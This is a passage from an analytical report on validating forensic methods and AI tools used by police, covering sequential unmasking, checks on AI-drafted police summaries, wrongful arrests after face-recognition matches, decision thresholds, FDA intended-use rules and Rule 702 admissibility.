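3. If someone's DNA is expected in the sample, such as the victim's, the analyst sees that profile next and updates the record.
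4. The laboratory calculates how many people in the relevant population would fit as the unknown contributor.
5. Only then does the analyst see the suspect's profile and check it against the written record.

Laboratories already interpret evidence without a suspect's profile when they search a DNA database for an unknown offender, so the procedure is clearly feasible.

In the original version of sequential unmasking, analysts could freely change their first reading after seeing the suspect's profile, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that this makes a biased change visible but does not prevent it. They didn't want to forbid all changes, because examiners who see a suspect's fingerprint can notice a real feature they had missed. Their *linear* sequential unmasking limits the changes. A laboratory might cap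 the number, or let examiners add features but not delete any. It might also have examiners rate their confidence in each judgment before seeing the suspect's sample. An examiner could then revise a tentative judgment fairly freely, but the laboratory could prohibit changes to a confident one or require a blind review by a colleague.

An expanded version from 2021 covers work that involves no side-by-side comparison, such as pathology and digital forensics. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned the expanded version into a worksheet. The user rates each piece of information from 1 to 5 on how strongly it pushes towards a conclusion, how open it is to interpretation and how irrelevant it is to the task. For example, a colleague's opinion of the same evidence scores 4, 3 and 5 respectively. Examiners see high-scoring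 information late or not at all.

Some biasing information is also useful. A fingerprint database ranks its candidates by similarity, and the ranking can sway the examiner. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would see the ranks and scores only after reaching a conclusion, and would have to justify in writing any change to that conclusion.

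### Evidence for the procedure

The 2008 proposal drew two published objections. The biologist Jeffrey Wells supported its aim but pointed out that nobody knew how often this bias affected DNA work, so nobody would know whether the procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, added that many of the studies cited in its defence had tested students. One of these studies had found that context made no difference to how 48 forensic science students read fingerprints.

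Krane and colleagues replied with details of a small 1984 experiment by L. S. Miller. Twelve trained document examiners, four of whom were qualified to testify in court, compared the signatures on three forged cheques with known handwriting. Six of them received handwriting from one suspect, along with potentially biasing information. Four of these six wrongly decided that the suspect had signed the cheques, and one was inconclusive. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no case information, and all six correctly cleared all three. If the two procedures were equally good, the chance that all four examiners who made a false identification would be in the first group is

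C(6,4) / C(12,4) = 15/495 ≈ 3 percent.

The experiment is suggestive, but Miller changed both the information and the number of suspects, so it is unclear which change helped. Hiding case information is also only one part of sequential unmasking.

Making people commit to an answer before they see contextual information does not always stop them from changing it. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes experiments on deaths from a single gunshot wound, in which participants who had reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the circumstances of the death. The order of the information made little or no difference. These changes were not necessarily mistakes, because an autopsy may reveal little about whether such a death was suicide or homicide. The early commitment did leave a record of the changes.

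Krane and colleagues argued that laboratories should not wait for more data, since the procedure costs virtually nothing and other sciences use blinding routinely. Their argument is persuasive for a laboratory, where the analyst has to interpret the evidence anyway and the procedure changes only the order. However, Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to experts who had followed procedures to reduce bias. A laboratory that adopts such a procedure without measuring its errors may therefore gain more in credibility than in accuracy.

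### Writing an account before opening the draft

Someone who uses a generative tool can follow the same order by recording their own account before opening the output. The ACLU of Missouri's *AI generated police reports raise concerns around transparency bias* recommends that officers record their memories before an AI draft can contaminate them. Dror similarly recommends that jurors hear a recording before they read its transcript.

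The rule on changing an account should be stricter than in a DNA laboratory. A suspect's profile can bias an analyst, but it is also evidence, whereas a generated summary contains no evidence beyond its source. The officer should therefore change an account only because of something in the source, not merely because the summary differs.

Suppose an officer has recorded an interview with a shop clerk after a robbery, and the software produces this summary:

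1. The clerk said that a man came in at about 9.40 p.m. and asked for cigarettes.
2. When she turned around, he took cash from the till.
3. He had a knife in his hand.
4. He drove away in a silver Honda.
5. She said she would recognise him again.

The first two sentences are correct. But the clerk said, "I didn't see a knife, but he kept one hand in his pocket." She heard a car pull away but didn't see it, and she said she "might" know the man again. The summary also leaves out a second man she mentioned, who was waiting by the door.

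Before opening the summary, the officer writes a few lines from memory, rates their confidence in each point, and saves a version that nobody can edit. The lines include "no knife seen" and "heard a car". The summary contradicts both, so the officer replays those passages and corrects sentences 3 and 4 of the summary. If the recording had shown that the officer was wrong, the log would contain the old and new versions of the officer's note, the time in the recording and the reason for the change. That reason has to come from the recording ("Replayed 03:05, she says she heard a car"), not from the summary ("the summary has a Honda").

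The officer wrote nothing about whether the clerk could recognise the man, and forgot the man by the door, so the officer didn't catch the error in sentence 5 or the omission. Writing an account first helps people catch conflicts with what they remember, but not errors about things they never noticed or have forgotten. It also doesn't help a detective who wasn't at the interview, unless the detective listens to the recording first, in which case they hardly need the summary.

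### Links to the source and marked gaps

A tool can link each claim to the place in the source it came from. The link on sentence 5 would play the clerk saying that she "might" know the man, and an officer could correct the sentence in seconds. Links should lead to the recording, not the transcript.

The link on sentence 3 would lead to a passage in which the clerk says she did not see a knife. A program that checks only whether the passage exists would approve the sentence. Links also would not reveal that the man by the door was left out, because an omitted sentence has no link to check.

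The tool can also mark what the evidence does not show, as Draft One is meant to do with its INSERT statements. Instead of sentence 4, the summary might contain "Car heard but not seen; colour and make not stated." This keeps the Honda out of the summary and gives the detective a question to ask the next witness. But the model has to detect the gap, and it can also mark one where none exists. If the clerk did name the colour and the software missed it, "not stated" is a false claim about the interview.

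Forensic scientists in Brazil have built several of these safeguards into Charlie, software that the civil police in the Federal District use to extract facts from large collections of forensic reports (Carneiro, Meirelles and colleagues, *CHARLIE*, 2026). Charlie runs on in-house computers. It splits large requests into small ones, so a request for six facts from each of 2,000 reports becomes 12,000 questions. For each question, it searches the reports for relevant passages and gives them to a language model. It stores each answer with a link to the source document and records "null" when it finds no answer. It also logs every step and checks the results for missing fields and inconsistencies. Human analysts review all outputs before official use.

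The developers did not measure whether these safeguards work. Their evaluation consists of two qualitative case studies, one on traffic accidents and one on the killing of women. It reports no error rate and does not compare results with the safeguards switched off. The developers acknowledge that a failed search can produce a null even when the answer is in the documents, so a label such as "not found" would be more accurate than "not stated".

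How many errors human review catches depends on what the analysts check. Analysts who read only the finished tables would miss most plausible errors. Comparing 12,000 answers with their sources would take 100 hours at 30 seconds each, which is feasible for an annual accident report. A few wrong entries do little harm to a map of dangerous roads, but a similar error in a suspect's file could affect an arrest.

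### A checker who has not seen the output

The method for measuring omissions can also check a single summary. A second person listens to the recording without seeing the summary and lists the main facts. In the robbery example, this step is the most likely to reveal that the summary omits the man by the door. It would also expose the errors in sentences 3, 4 and 5 if the list covers those points.

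If listing everything takes too long, the checker can answer a few open questions instead. "What did she say about the car?" is better than "Did she say it was a silver Honda?" Dror similarly advises asking people who may recognise someone on video whether they can identify anyone, not whether they can see a particular suspect. Even open questions can reveal information, since asking about a knife suggests there may have been one. Adding a few neutral questions on other subjects would help disguise the important ones.

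A blind check cannot settle what was said in passages that both listeners find hard to hear, or show whether the clerk was telling the truth. The second listener also has to stay independent, which the FBI's verifiers in the Mayfield case failed to do.

### How well people catch the errors

The usual safeguard, having the officer read and correct the draft, is less demanding than any of these. In a Carnegie Mellon University exercise, experienced police officers corrected reports in which the researchers had invented details, omitted others and put events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, written by the project's organiser, does not give the share of errors the officers caught. It also cautions that they had no training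 in editing AI text and that the exercise did not take place in a police department.

Reviewers can also fail when comparing faces. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes searches in which none of the candidates was the perpetrator. In the task with random machine confidence scores, 74 percent of participants still identified one of them as the perpetrator.

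Spearing and colleagues tested whether actively monitoring for errors or watching body-camera footage protects readers from misinformation in AI-written police reports. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The misinformation made their memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they strongly identified with the police. The researchers found both safeguards "largely effective" at reducing these effects.

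"Largely effective" is hard to quantify because the paper's abstract gives no effect sizes. In the conference abstract *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) call the protection "partial". The two descriptions are compatible, but a department would want to know whether a tenth or a third of the harm remained.

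Older evidence also suggests that footage offers limited protection. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, had people watch body-camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or both. According to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage witnesses can be misled*, the false report misled people even when the footage did not support it. Those who identified more closely with the police relied on the report more. The results may differ from Spearing's because Spearing's participants already had an accurate account in memory when they encountered the false one. That would support recording an account first, but comparing two separate experiments gives only weak evidence for it.

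Spearing's results may not fully apply to working officers. An officer remembers an event they took part in, and that memory should be harder to overwrite than the memory of a page of text. But the officer may have attended several similar calls that week and read hundreds of drafts that seemed fine. If identifying with the police makes people more vulnerable to false detail, officers may be more vulnerable than the public, though the experiment does not show this. The results probably apply more directly to prosecutors and supervisors, who, like the participants, know the incident only from what they read.

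The two studies also differ in that Spearing and colleagues measured what people remembered and believed, while the Carnegie Mellon researchers measured which errors stayed in the report. An officer can remember that there was no knife and still overlook the sentence that mentions one.

A warning label is a weaker safeguard. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 participants. A misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought its author was a human or an AI. Warning them in advance about AI reduced their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer had no effect either. Debunking the false content worked better, but someone has to find the error first.

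### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Planted errors can test a department's own reviewers as well as the scorers in a study. Suppose the department plants 50 false details in a batch of drafts and the officers catch 36, or 72 percent. If they also correct 18 real errors in the same drafts, the estimated number of real errors is

18 / 0.72 = 25,

so about seven remain. Fifty planted errors give only a rough catch rate, somewhere between 58 and 83 percent, which puts the number remaining between about 4 and 13.

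The squirrels Axon plants as errors are too easy to spot for this calculation. It would be better to plant errors that copy mistakes the tool has made before, such as a dropped "not" or an unsupported car colour. The Federation of American Scientists brief suggests retraining individual officers if only a few often miss errors, and looking for a wider problem if many do.

A realistic planted error is dangerous if it reaches a real case file, so the software should keep a list of what it planted and block filing until it has removed any errors the officer missed. Testing on copies of old cases is safer, although officers who know they are being tested may read more carefully. Planted errors do not test whether officers notice omissions, unless the testers also delete true statements and see whether officers restore them. A department can also compare a sample of finished reports with the footage,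 as police in Boulder, Colorado, tried in monthly audits.

### Withdrawing a false claim

Some errors will get through every check. Suppose nobody corrects sentence 4, and the silver Honda appears in a briefing, a vehicle alert and a request for traffic camera footage before anyone replays the interview. Correcting the summary then would still leave the false detail in the other three documents.

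To trace the copies of a false claim, a department needs a record of where each claim went. The software can give each sentence an identifier that stays attached when someone copies the sentence into another document. If the claim turns out to be false, searching for the identifier finds those copies. Some people will have retyped the claim by hand. If it mentions a Honda, a text search for "Honda" finds some of these versions but misses a note about "a light-coloured hatchback". Neither search finds what people said in a meeting.

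Each person who received the claim then needs a specific correction, such as "The clerk heard a car but did not see it. Disregard the silver Honda." A notice that the summary "may contain errors" would resemble the disclaimers that failed in the misinformation experiments. Even after a specific correction, the false detail will still influence some people's reasoning, so someone who never saw the detail should review any important decision based on it.

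Decisions based on a false claim can stand even after the claim is removed. Suppose the camera search led to a Honda owner, and the clerk then picked him out of a lineup. Deleting the car from the file does not undo her identification. Investigators have to ask what evidence they would have against him if the summary had never mentioned a Honda. He was in the lineup only because of an invented car, and the clerk had said only that she "might" recognise the robber.

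Small errors need correcting too, because defence lawyers can bring up a false detail whenever the officer who signed the report testifies in later cases, even if the detail had no bearing on the original case.

### The time these steps take

Police mostly adopt these tools to save time. In one survey cited in the Federation of American Scientists brief, 62 percent of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports. Some vendors have claimed that AI can cut that time by 80 to 90 percent. Requiring an account written beforehand, a replay and a second listener for every draft may use up most of the time saved.

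The time saving was uncertain to begin with. The randomised trial of Draft One found no saving, and Techdirt reports that officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, spent much of their time removing irrelevant material from drafts, fixing inaccuracies and adding missing facts. An officer who saves 20 minutes by not checking also exposes others, including the person the report is about, to the consequences of any errors.

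However, the claim that sequential unmasking costs virtually nothing does not apply here. A DNA analyst does the same work in a different order, while an officer who writes an account first does some of the work the software was supposed to replace. Osborne argues in *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* that human oversight is meaningful only if people have the time, training and authority to challenge the tool. A department that wants this kind of review has to budget for it.

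The steps take very different amounts of time. Suppose the robbery interview lasts 12 minutes and the software saves 20 minutes of typing. Writing a short account takes 3 minutes and opening the five links takes 2, which leaves a saving of 15 minutes. Those two steps would probably correct the knife, the Honda and the "might". Finding the man by the door requires a full replay, which reduces the saving to 3 minutes. A blind check by a colleague takes another 15 minutes, making the process 12 minutes slower than working without the software. If the department does that check on one randomly chosen report in ten, it adds an average of 1.5 minutes per report. The department would then learn how often the quicker steps fail, but the check would not correct the other nine reports.

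## How strict the standard should be for each use

Fifteen minutes of a colleague's time to check a summary is easy to justify if the summary may put somebody in jail, but hard to justify if it only decides which folder a file goes in. The uses below are in rough order of consequence.

| Use of the output | Who can still catch an error | Harm done by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting files | Anyone who later opens the file | Delay, or evidence that nobody reads |
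| Suggesting a lead | The detective, a supervisor, a judge asked for a warrant | Wasted hours, intrusive questions to an innocent person |
| Public appeal | Detectives who check the tips | Suspicion of a lookalike, altered witness memories |
| Search or arrest | Prosecutor, defence lawyer, judge at the first hearing | A searched home, a night or several months in jail, a lost job |
| Charge | Defence lawyer, trial judge, jury | Legal costs, longer detention, pressure to plead guilty |
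| Proof at trial | Appeal courts, often years later | Conviction and prison |

The order is only rough because sorting can do serious damage too. If software marks the one statement that clears a suspect as irrelevant, no one may ever discover the error. Police can also detain someone within minutes of getting a lead. In February 2026 a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's number plate, and officers held an innocent couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reports that the officers realised their mistake several minutes later.

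### How sure is sure enough

Let *p* be the probability that an output is true, *C*₁ the cost of acting on a false output, and *C*₂ the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting does harm only if the output is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. Not acting has an expected cost of *pC*₂. Acting is the better choice only if

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is a 10/11, or 91 percent, probability of guilt. The threshold for following up a lead is much lower. Suppose a visit to check a false lead wastes one hour, while ignoring a true lead adds 19 hours of work. The visit is then worthwhile if the lead has more than a 1/20, or 5 percent, chance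 of being true.

No one can say exactly how many hours of detective work equal a month in jail, so a precise threshold means little. But the gap between 5 and 91 percent is so wide that a large gap would remain even if people disagreed a lot about how to weigh the two.

A tool's error rate does not give *p*. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 candidates, which might be faces in a database or messages that may contain a threat. It flags 90 percent of the true ones and 1 percent of the false ones. If 20 candidates are true, it flags 18 of them and about 10 of the other 980, so the share of flagged candidates that are true is

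18 / (18 + 9.8) ≈ 65 percent.

If only one candidate is true, the share is

0.9 / (0.9 + 9.99) ≈ 8 percent.

The tool is equally accurate in both cases. Either result would be enough to justify the detective's visit but far from enough to justify a conviction. If none of the candidates is true, every flag is a false positive.

Detectives seldom know which of these situations they are in, because the culprit's photograph may not be in the database. Police in St. Louis search more than 250,000 mug shots. Brooke Lima, a public defender there, described the system to The Washington Post as "a search engine that is determined to give you a result".

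### The exemption for leads

Police departments often argue that a tool that only suggests leads does not need validation, because leads are not evidence. Police in Goodyear, Arizona, say they use their ChatGPT portraits to generate leads, not as grounds for arrest. The Fargo, North Dakota, police policy *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) similarly calls a face-recognition result "an investigative lead only".

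There is a good case for this exemption, because detectives already follow up anonymous calls and pencil sketches, which are also unreliable, without requiring validation studies. According to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, a Cleveland judge similarly likened a match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough by itself for a search warrant.

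Speed can also save lives. Suppose a child is missing and a search flags the 11 candidates from the second example. There is a 90 percent chance that the right person is among them, and at ten minutes each, detectives could check them all in under two hours. The list is worth checking even though each name has only an 8 percent chance of being right.

Investigators can also use leads well. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) reports that police credit face recognition with helping solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Federal investigators in that case also collected plenty of other evidence, such as phone locations and social media posts, and the case led to more than 1,200 convictions.

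These arguments all assume that somebody properly checks the lead before it does serious harm. Face recognition is the best test of that assumption because police have used it for years under the same "lead only" rule, although the software picks out existing photographs rather than generating new ones.

### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

By 10 June 2026, 15 people in the United States were publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested based on incorrect matches (ACLU, *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The ACLU's list of states does not include Kentucky, so the count seems to leave out Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Including him would bring the total to at least 16. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, September 2026) describes the case of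 a Jacksonville man called "Nick", who may already be among the 15.

Other organisations count differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a count of at least nine as of March 2026. The Washington Post includes Jason Vernau, whom Miami police arrested over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, but the ACLU's list of names does not. The software had correctly identified him, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer.

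These figures are all minimums, because police and prosecutors rarely disclose that they used the software. Some cases take years to emerge. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but hers was only the fourteenth case on the list Yu and Wessler published in 2026 in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*.

No one knows how many facial recognition searches American police run, so the count of wrongful arrests cannot give an error rate. Detroit is a partial exception. According to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, officers there ran 100 searches in 2023, one of which led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. One in 100 is alarming, but it probably overstates the usual rate because that year stands out for a known mistake.

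Investigators' actions after the match are better documented. The cases below come from The Washington Post, the ACLU, MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) and Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job*.

| Person, and who sought the arrest | What police did after the match | What should have stopped them | Time in custody |
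|---|---|---|---|
| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland police | Compared photographs by eye | Posts placing her in Oklahoma; another name on a fraudulent cheque | Six months |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis area police | Steered a victim with a brain injury towards his photograph | The victim first chose another man | 16 months, partly because he removed an ankle monitor |
| Robert Dillon, Jacksonville Beach police | Showed a photo lineup | The suspect was a "regular" at a restaurant five hours from Dillon's home | One night |
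| Angela Lipps, Fargo police | Compared video with her photographs | The software had searched a different image | More than five months |
| Jalil Richardson, Jacksonville police | Showed a photo lineup | Timecards put him at work nearly 400 miles away | 83 days |

In Lipps's case, police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photograph from a fake ID through the software, and Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that they had also run the surveillance photos. Even a correct match to the ID would not have shown who was carrying it. A Fargo detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driving licence photo, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). West Fargo police, who had the same match, charged nobody in their own case because they lacked enough evidence. US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting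 four young children, TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports.

These are cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often police check leads properly. To find out, The Washington Post identified 75 departments that used face recognition and obtained records of arrests from 40. The records from 23 were detailed enough to show whether officers had corroborated matches, and 15 of those departments had arrested people without any independent evidence. A department counted if it did this even once, so the result, nearly two-thirds, is a share of departments and not of arrests. But most of the 15 were breaking their own rules by doing so.

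The Post also examined eight wrongful arrests. According to Lazzaro's breakdown in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (2025), police failed to check alibis in six, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three, and ignored contradictory evidence in two.

### Checks that repeat the mistake

Photo lineups failed in at least seven of the cases on the ACLU's list. A face search selects people because they resemble the suspect, and a witness may pick the match for the same reason, so the lineup may not be an independent check. Two witnesses picked Dillon, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

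A made-up example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 5 percent of the time. A pick is then 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the probability of guilt from the 8 percent in the earlier example to about 52 percent. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses pick 40 percent of the time, a pick is only 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and the probability rises only to 12 percent. Lookalikes cause the same problem for a detective comparing two photographs by eye.

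Timecards, phone locations and fingerprints are better checks because they do not depend on what the suspect looks like. Likewise, if a model generates a claim about a silver Honda, a paint fragment from the getaway car would be a better check than finding a silver Honda nearby.

A judge could also stop a weak lead by refusing a warrant, but only if the detective explains where the lead came from. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon, alleges that police left out the poor quality of the surveillance image and a plate-reader search that found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. In Osorio's case, a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss the lawsuit against the detective. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge saw "good reason" to think that a full account of how the detective had identified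 Osorio would have led to the warrant being denied.

### What remains of the exemption

Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that police, not the software, are to blame for these failures. That is largely right about the arrests. A more accurate program would not have helped Vernau, whom the software identified correctly. But validation is still necessary, and it has to cover what officers do with a match as well as the software.

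The threshold rule shows why this matters even for a lead. The cost of acting on a false lead includes the chance that it survives every check and ends in a wrongful arrest. If *w* is the cost of the wasted visit, *r* the chance of a wrongful arrest, and *A* the cost of that arrest, then

*C*₁ = *w* + *rA*.

As before, a wasted visit counts as one hour and a missed lead as 19. A wrongful arrest counts here as 1,000 hours, which is probably far too low. If one false lead in 1,000 ends in an arrest, *C*₁ is 2 and the threshold is 2/21, or about 10 percent. If one in 20 does, *C*₁ is 51 and the threshold rises to about 73 percent. A department with poor checks therefore needs much better leads than one with good checks, although departments often rely on their leads because their checks are poor.

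The comparison with anonymous tips also has limits. Detectives know that callers can be mistaken or malicious, whereas an officer told Richardson's wife that her husband had been charged because he was an "85% match". Such a percentage is normally a similarity score, not the probability that two photographs show the same person. Because police classify the match as a lead, prosecutors may never mention it in court, in which case the defence has no chance to challenge it.

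Detectives could reasonably follow up untested leads in an emergency, or when a false one would waste only an hour. They should still record every lead and what became of it, which would soon show how many were false. An arrest should require evidence that does not depend on the match. Detroit moved in this direction after settling a lawsuit over another wrongful arrest. Its officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has a similar law. Without such a rule, a lineup may be enough for an arrest. The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a lineup. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 after finding that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out.

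Fargo's first response dealt with only part of the problem. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reports that the city's temporary rules require a commander's approval before a search and bar searches through other local departments. The second rule would have blocked the match to Lipps, but requiring approval before a search does not make anyone check the result.

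### Other ways to set the standard

An error ceiling, such as a false positive rate below 1 percent, is easy for a department to write into a contract and audit, but it doesn't determine how often a tool's flags are true. The tool in the earlier example has a false positive rate of about 1 percent, yet its flags were true 65 percent of the time in one pool and 8 percent in the other. A ceiling strict enough for a murder trial would also rule out harmless uses, such as sorting old theft reports.

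Requiring software to be no worse than the human practice it replaces is more realistic, because rejecting a tool leaves that practice in place, however inaccurate it is. This is probably the most useful comparison for investigative leads, as in the proposed test of ChatGPT portraits against pencil sketches. But nobody has measured how accurate much of the human practice is. Where someone has, the standard may be very low. Dentists comparing bite marks were wrong about one time in six, so software that was wrong one time in seven could pass.

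A tool that is more accurate than people on average can also do more harm. If it makes half as many errors per search but is so cheap that police run ten times as many searches, the number of errors rises fivefold. Averages can also hide differences between groups. Federal tests in 2019 found that some face-recognition programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they did white men. The gap may be smaller in newer programs, but a department should still ask for results by group.

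Others would hold software to the standard courts apply to human experts. That standard is familiar, but it can be lenient. The National Academies explain that experience alone can qualify a witness under the federal rules, and one judge let a fingerprint expert testify after finding the witness "barely" qualified. The side offering the testimony has to show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable, a much weaker requirement than a 91 percent chance that the conclusion is true. The standard also applies only when someone offers the evidence in court, and most of the people in the table of wrongful arrests had spent months in jail before prosecutors dropped their cases.

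The strictest proposal is to exclude a tool whenever ground truth is unavailable. This would have kept bite mark testimony out of court until researchers tested it. But even when ground truth is unavailable in a case, it may be available in a test, such as one that uses surveillance photos of known volunteers. Exclusion makes more sense for a chatbot's guess at a motive, because testers seldom have a reliable answer to check it against. Such a guess should never support an arrest, but a detective could use it to decide which bank records to request, because the records can confirm or refute it.

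### Medical devices and intended use

Medical regulation comes closer to matching the evidence to the use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for evidence suited to a product's *intended use*, meaning the purpose for which its maker offers it.

The FDA requires different evidence for software that reads medical scans depending on how it will be used. If a company sells the software to move suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue, the radiologist still reads every scan, so the company has to show effective triage, such as a shorter wait for urgent cases. If the company sells it to help radiologists detect disease, it has to show that they read scans more accurately with the software than without it. The same algorithm could be in both products. The second test covers the doctor and the software together, and the face-recognition cases suggest that police need this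 kind of test too.

Generative tools are harder to fit into this system because a chatbot can answer questions far outside its stated purpose. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in general, in which it asked makers to describe the intended user, the product's place in clinical work, and how they would monitor performance after sale. When an FDA advisory committee considered generative AI for mental health that November, the agency had not yet authorised any such device.

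Under American law, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device if the doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. The FDA's earlier guidance treated software that offered only one recommendation as a device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this position, saying it would not enforce the device rules against some of these products when only one option was clinically appropriate.

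Like the exemption for police leads, this one is weak because it depends on a busy professional to check a plausible answer. But it does require that the doctor can see the reasons for the recommendation. A police force could similarly exempt a generated lead from full validation only if the lead links to the recording or document it came from.

Doctors may use an authorised medical device for purposes other than its intended use, and a maker's knowledge that they do so does not by itself change that intended use. A face-recognition company can likewise label its product "for leads only" while its customers make arrests with it. A label for police tools would therefore have to bind the department as well as the vendor, as Detroit's rule on arrest warrants does.

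## How courts, legislatures and regulators apply a standard

A police department that adopts a generative tool seldom has to prove that the tool works. Trial judges are the obvious people to demand that proof, since they have for decades had the power to exclude unreliable expert evidence.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges how to screen scientific testimony. A judge should ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. No single factor is decisive. The older *Frye* test, which the judge applied in the Puloka case, relies on general acceptance alone.

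In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case involving an expert who had examined a failed tyre, the Supreme Court held that judges must check the reliability of technical and experience-based testimony as well as scientific testimony. The prosecutors' argument to PCAST that feature comparison was a technical skill and not a science was therefore weaker than they suggested. But the Court also let judges decide which *Daubert* factors fit each case, so one judge can insist on an error rate while another relies on the examiner's training. Both rulings may stand, because appeal courts overturn them only for an abuse of discretion.

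Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets out the test in four parts. The side calling an expert must show the judge that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the expert used reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The last two correspond roughly to foundational validity and validity as applied.

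The words "more likely than not" were added to the rule only in December 2023. Judges were already supposed to use that standard, but many courts had left the rule's requirements for the jury to weigh, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts the evidence rules. The amendment also changed the fourth part of the rule to cover the expert's *opinion*, which gives judges a clearer basis for stopping an examiner from claiming too much for a sound method.

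The committee had forensic experts particularly in mind. In its explanatory note, it advised them not to claim absolute certainty for a subjective method, and said that judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate. "Where possible" is a large exception, because the note contains no instruction to exclude the evidence if nobody has measured the error rate. Neither the rule nor the note sets a maximum error rate.

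### What judges did with PCAST's findings

PCAST's 2016 report made it possible to test whether judges enforce validation, because it rated several methods that courts had long admitted. PCAST found fingerprint comparison valid, though with a higher error rate than jurors probably assume. Firearms comparison fell short because PCAST found only one suitably designed study, and bite mark comparison was far from valid. A judge who followed these findings would have admitted fingerprint evidence along with its error rate, excluded or restricted firearms evidence until more studies appeared, and excluded bite mark evidence.

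Courts have continued to admit fingerprint evidence. In *State v. McPhaul* (2017), a North Carolina appeals court held that a judge should not have admitted an examiner's conclusions, because the examiner could not explain how the method led to them in that case, but it upheld the conviction because it thought the error had made no difference. In *United States v. Bonds* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence question an examiner about the Brandon Mayfield mistake. That ruling is defensible, since one notorious error is little evidence of how often examiners err, but jurors who hear about neither the mistake nor an error rate have no basis for judging how reliable the method is.

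Judges have disagreed about whether firearms examiners may testify that a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), a judge in Washington, D.C. allowed an examiner to say only that a gun could not be excluded as the source of a cartridge case. In *United States v. Adams* (2020), Michael Mosman, a federal judge in Oregon, excluded the examiner's conclusion that a gun and some cartridge cases matched. Maryland's highest court reviewed the error-rate studies in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), including the dispute over inconclusive answers. It held, by four votes to three, that the examiner should not have told the jury without qualification that the bullets came from the defendant's gun. Many other judges have continued to admit the comparisons, often on condition that the examiner doesn't claim certainty.

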